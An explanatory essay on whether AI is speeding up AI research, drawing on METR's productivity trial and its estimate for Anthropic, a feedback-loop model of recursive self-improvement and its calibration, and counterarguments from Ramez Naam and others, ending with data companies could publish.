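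A trial that METR ran in early 2025 gives good reason to distrust such answers. Its abstract appears in Language Log's *The effect of AI tools on coding*. Sixteen experienced programmers did 246 tasks on software projects they had worked on for an average of five years, and METR decided at random whether they could use AI for each task. The programmers expected AI to cut the time by 24 percent, and afterwards they believed it had cut the time by 20 percent, but the tasks took 19 percent longer with AI.

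AI coding tools have improved enormously since then, so the trial is poor evidence about whether they slow people down today. It is still good evidence that programmers can be wrong about even the direction of the effect. In its May 2026 review of an Anthropic risk report, METR (2026) said a survey of Anthropic's staff provided little evidence because of programmers' difficulty in judging the effect, the small sample and the wording of the questions. Technical workers in METR's wider 2026 survey reported gains of 1.4 to 2 times, well below the figure from Anthropic's researchers.

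A research note from METR (July 2026) gives three possible reasons why an eightfold increase in code could overstate the gain to research. AI might need more than twice as many lines as a person to do the same job. Researchers might be writing code because they enjoy working with AI. Or AI might make people more than 20 times as fast at low-stakes programming that they would never have done before and that is worth only 5 to 20 percent as much as their normal work.

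In one of Anthropic's examples, from April 2026, Claude made more than 800 fixes that reduced one class of errors by a factor of a thousand. The engineer in charge thought a person would have needed four years to do this. But the company would not have assigned a person to it for that long, so the fixes were useful extra work and did not save four years of research.

Even a true gain in researchers' productivity would speed up research by less, because research also needs computing power. The METR note guesses that researchers would have to become about 3.5 times as productive to double the pace of R&D. If people and computing power combine as in MacAskill and Moorhouse's equation for cognitive work and equipment, this corresponds to giving people a weight of about 0.55. Ho and Whitfill's estimate for OpenAI was one-third. The choice makes a large difference:

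| Gain in researchers' productivity | Pace of R&D if people have a weight of 0.55 | Pace of R&D if people have a weight of one-third |
|---|---|---|
| 2 times | 1.5 times | 1.3 times |
| 4 times | 2.1 times | 1.6 times |
| 8 times | 3.1 times | 2 times |
| 12 times | 3.9 times | 2.3 times |

In its documentation for Mythos Preview, Anthropic put the overall gain in R&D at "well short of" 2 times. The fourfold gain that researchers reported would therefore be too high if human labor had a weight of 0.55 in R&D, but might be about right if the weight were one-third.

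More code also has to pass through the rest of the process. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reports that human review of code has become the constraint at Anthropic, so the company has automated some of it. Anthropic calculates that an automated reviewer would have caught about a third of the bugs behind past failures of its website, which leaves most of them for people to catch.

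The same thing seems to happen outside AI companies. Demirer, Musolff and Yang, whose study MIT Sloan described in September 2026, found that AI raised coding activity by as much as 180 percent but software releases by only 30 percent. Downloads did not keep pace with releases. For an AI company, the equivalent of a useful release is a better model, so the most important question is whether its models have started to improve faster.

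### Whether models are improving faster

Public data show fast progress in AI capabilities over the past two years, but no clear acceleration. According to Epoch AI, the best score on its capabilities index has risen by 14 or 15 points a year since 2024, nearly twice as fast as before. Between GPT-5 in August 2025 and GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, the best score rose from 150 to 167, or about 16 points a year. AI probably did not cause the 2024 speed-up, since Claude was writing only a few percent of Anthropic's code until early 2025.

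Anthropic says that the length of task AI can complete reliably now doubles about every four months, down from every seven months. In March 2024, its best model could do software tasks that take a person about four minutes. Two years later, its best model could do tasks that take a person 12 hours. But this measure has begun to fail for the strongest models, because METR has too few long tasks to test them.

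Todd's *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* tentatively concludes that an acceleration led by Anthropic may have begun, but that it was too early to tell. Mythos was a single data point, and Anthropic might have achieved it through an unusually large increase in training compute that it could not sustain.

Anthropic reported in September 2026 that AI had not yet caused a sustained doubling in its pace of progress. Estimates of the acceleration then rose quickly, and the blogger thezvi compares them in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. The September documentation for Claude Opus 5.5 put the pace at no less than 1.5 times the old rate, the documentation for Haiku 5.5 put it at about 1.7 times, and METR put it at 1.9 times on 5 November.

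Anthropic's models have improved 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did before, with a 95 percent interval from 1.5 to 2.8, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. The figure comes from METR's investigation inside Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October, and it measures progress on Anthropic's own version of Epoch AI's index. METR interviewed staff and saw internal data, including the scores of unreleased models.

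METR's overall judgement is slightly more cautious than this calculation. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR estimates roughly a doubling compared with the period from March 2024 to October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times.

This is better evidence than a count of code or a poll, because it measures how good the models are and comes from outsiders. METR also saw polls in which employees claimed to be 12 times as productive with Anthropic's best internal model. It treated them as very weak evidence, because people had answered with little effort and a gain in one person's productivity is not the same as a gain in the company's.

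METR is confident that faster growth in training compute, the explanation Todd had worried about, did not cause the acceleration. It guesses that AI accounts for about 80 percent of it. If the pace of progress has risen from 1 to 1.9, AI would account for about 0.7 of the 0.9 increase, enough by itself to make progress about 1.7 times as fast. That is less than a doubling, so METR's central estimate does not contradict what Anthropic reported in September. The 80 percent figure is much less certain than the 1.9. More staff, better data and more computing power for experiments could also have contributed.

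The acceleration is also easy to miss without Anthropic's private data. thezvi points out that someone who looks only at released models can argue that progress jumped once, with Mythos, and has otherwise continued at the same rate. The case for a continuing acceleration depends heavily on a few models that outsiders can't test.

METR gives several reasons why its estimate could be too high. Chan and Huamani report in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid CEO's call to slowdown* that the gain may apply only to well-specified tasks that a computer can grade, not to messier work. Progress before October 2025 may also have been unusually slow, which would make any later pace look fast. METR's researchers disagreed about parts of the evidence. But the estimate could soon be too low if Anthropic automates more of its research.

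Readers have to take much of this on trust, because Anthropic had the right to remove confidential information from the report, and METR says the company removed most of the evidence it considered most useful. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, accepted that this makes METR's work harder to check. In a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he said the details were commercially sensitive and might show other companies how to go faster. He agreed with many of METR's conclusions but thought it was hard to say exactly how much AI was speeding up the research.

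Anthropic had an incentive to show fast progress, because it was about to sell shares to the public and investors tend to like fast progress. But the finding was also awkward for the company, whose chief executive had just called for a slower pace. KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says* reports METR's view that Anthropic's public risk report in August had understated the acceleration. METR takes no payment from AI companies, although they give it free use of their models.

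### How strong the feedback loop is

A doubled pace does not show that AI progress has begun to feed itself. The pace could double once, as researchers learn to work with AI, and then stay there. Cunningham and colleagues try to work out how strong the feedback would have to be for the acceleration to continue without any growth in staff or computing power. They divide the loop into three links, each of which somebody could measure:

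- how much AI algorithms improve when research effort grows;
- how much more capable the models become when the algorithms improve;
- how much research effort grows when the models become more capable.

The strength of the loop is the product of these three numbers. If it is above 1, each improvement leads to a larger one and progress keeps accelerating, but if it is below 1, the effects of each improvement die away.

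Cunningham and colleagues use a value of 1 for the effect of research on algorithms, because algorithmic efficiency and research effort have both roughly tripled each year. They use 6.5 for the effect of algorithms on capability, because scores on Epoch AI's index rise by about 6.5 points each time training compute grows by a factor of about 2.7. They assume that better algorithms help as much as an equal increase in compute.

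They have almost no direct evidence of how much a more capable model adds to research effort. They therefore calculate what it would have to be. If x is the proportional gain in research effort from one more point on the index, acceleration sustains itself when:

1 × 6.5 × x > 1

This gives an x of about 0.15, hence their 15 percent threshold. To see whether AI has reached it, they compare Claude 3.7 Sonnet, from February 2025, with Claude Opus 4.8, which scores 16 points higher. They assume that the earlier model did not speed up engineers and that AI now makes them four times as fast, the figure Anthropic's staff reported. A fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9 percent per point, because 1.09 to the 16th power is about 4. The strength of the loop is then 1 × 6.5 × 0.09, or about 0.6.

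A loop of this strength would not cause an explosion, but it would make outside investment in research much more productive. An improvement of 1 percent would lead to a further 0.6 percent, then 0.36 percent, and so on, for a total of about 2.5 percent. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* makes a similar distinction in a different model, where AI can progress rapidly without amplifying itself. The loop can also pass the threshold before anybody sees progress accelerate, so a steady trend is weak evidence that the loop is still below it.

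### How loose the calibration is

Two of the nine authors describe their calibration as a very loose first draft in their note for METR. It is easy to see why, because the result changes a great deal with reasonable changes to the inputs. Cunningham and colleagues list several estimates of how fast algorithms improve. If research effort still triples each year and each point still adds 9 percent, the loop has these strengths:

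| Estimate of algorithmic progress | Improvement per year | Strength of the loop |
|---|---|---|
| Initial training, small models | 1.5-fold | 0.2 |
| Initial training, largest models | 2.5-fold | 0.5 |
| Initial training, the estimate they use | 3-fold | 0.6 |
| All stages of training, lower estimate | 3.5-fold | 0.7 |
| All stages of training, higher estimate | 10-fold | 1.2 |

If the highest estimate is right, the loop is already strong enough to sustain an acceleration. That estimate covers everything developers do to a model, not just initial training, so it is closer to what matters for capabilities, but there is less agreement about it.

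The 9 percent is also doubtful. It probably overstates the average gain, because people tend to exaggerate how much AI helps them. The fourfold figure also describes only the gain to people's work, which is one part of research. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that researchers' pay makes up about a third of the cost of training models. If the gain to research as a whole is a third as large, each point adds about 3 percent, and the strength of the loop falls to 0.2.

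But an average over 16 points can also hide a recent rise. If the whole fourfold gain had come from the last eight points, each of those would have added about 19 percent, which is above the threshold. Cunningham and colleagues think the effect of each point has been growing, though nobody has the data to show how fast. Their conclusion that the loop is too weak therefore applies to the period since early 2025 as a whole, and may not hold for the latest models.

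An acceleration could also turn out to be a temporary "growth spurt." If AI can improve only one of two processes that each use half of the computing power for training, progress will be fast at first, but by Amdahl's law training will still need at least half as much computing power as before. AI is most likely to help with work whose results are easy to check, such as making code run faster. METR's estimate for Anthropic might reflect such a spurt, because it depends on tasks that are easy to grade.

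### Naam's case against an explosion

The futurist Ramez Naam thinks the loop is much weaker than Cunningham and colleagues' central estimate suggests. In *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?* (September 2026), he calculated that it would have to be 5 to 10 times stronger to sustain itself. By contrast, a loop in which each point adds 9 percent would need to be only about 1.7 times stronger to reach the 15 percent threshold. Much of the gap could come from how one treats the gains that staff report. If each point adds 3 percent to research as a whole, the loop would have to be five times stronger, the bottom of Naam's range.

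In the same month, Dario Amodei wrote in an essay that recursive self-improvement was starting to happen across the industry. Amodei and Naam disagree less than it seems. Naam accepts that AI is already helping to improve AI, and he expects progress to be incredibly fast by the standards of almost any other technology, but he denies that this feedback is close to becoming a runaway process.

The blog noahpinion, in *Does it really matter if there’s an intelligence explosion?*, summarises his arguments:

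- OpenAI's data show that AI can automate only short stretches of the research process.
- Each increase in AI's abilities should speed up research by less than the last, because research has diminishing returns.
- For the same reason, accelerating progress would require exponentially more money and computing power.
- AI progress has not yet accelerated.

The claim that progress had not accelerated was reasonable in September, when only the public record was available. METR's report has since made the claim much harder to defend in Anthropic's case, though the claim is still a fair description of the best publicly available models.

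The argument about short stretches of research correctly describes what AI can do alone. But METR found that Anthropic's staff mostly use AI as an assistant, and that AI's fully autonomous contributions are still minor. If the pace has still nearly doubled, AI can speed up research considerably without finishing whole projects. It would probably have to finish them for research to speed up much further, because people would otherwise become the bottleneck.

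METR's report does not refute the arguments about diminishing returns, because a faster pace at one company does not show how many resources each advance required. Luis Garicano and Alex Imas, whose work noahpinion also describes, agree that AI progress has accelerated but find that each unit of progress now takes more resources. They estimate that ideas in AI research are probably getting harder to find. As with computer chips, this makes an explosion less likely but does not rule it out.

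The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel expects AI to overcome these difficulties as it did in mathematics. AI went from failing at simple sums to solving famous open problems within about three years. He thinks AI research resembles mathematics because people can check the results and give AI thousands of rounds of practice. He adds that AI already works about ten times as fast as a person and works through nights and weekends, so one automated researcher could do roughly 50 times as much work each week.

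The comparison works well for tasks such as speeding up training code, where AI has improved about as quickly as one would expect from Patel's argument. It works less well for ideas that matter only in the largest models, because testing those ideas is much slower and more expensive than checking a formal proof.

Forecasters have recently been too cautious about the near term. According to thezvi, METR's team had not expected a substantial acceleration, and the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected only 1.15 to 1.3 times for 2026. He adds that a naive extrapolation puts fully automated AI research less than a year away. That extrapolation assumes the pace will keep rising as it has over one year, which it would not do if the rise came from a growth spurt or a one-time gain from better tools. In a METR study from August 2025, experts gave a 20 percent chance that growth in effective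 compute would triple by 2029, and skilled generalist forecasters gave 8 percent. A doubling at one company makes those estimates look low, though it is still short of a tripling.

### What companies could publish

METR saw no evidence of a major obstacle in algorithms, computing power or data that would stop Anthropic's progress over the next 12 months. It has little confidence in this conclusion because its understanding of the obstacles changed several times during the investigation. Anthropic redacted the analysis, so outside economists can't examine it.

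Cunningham and colleagues list the figures that would most improve their estimate. They found no public data on how much computing power companies use to run AI systems for research, which is one of the largest gaps. They would also like to know the training compute of models released since 2024, because without it nobody can separate the effect of better algorithms from that of bigger training runs. Staff numbers would be more useful if companies counted researchers and engineers separately.

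Other figures would require new experiments. A company could replace the 9 percent with a measurement of how much more its researchers achieve with a slightly better model. It could also test AI systems on problems that arise in training its own models, instead of on benchmark questions, and compare their results with those of people and mixed teams on the same budget.

The easiest proposal to carry out is to ask research managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, with twice the computing power, and with both. Their answers would be opinions, with the same weaknesses as the polls on productivity. But managers make such choices whenever they divide a budget, and a competitor would learn very little from the answers about how the company trains its models.
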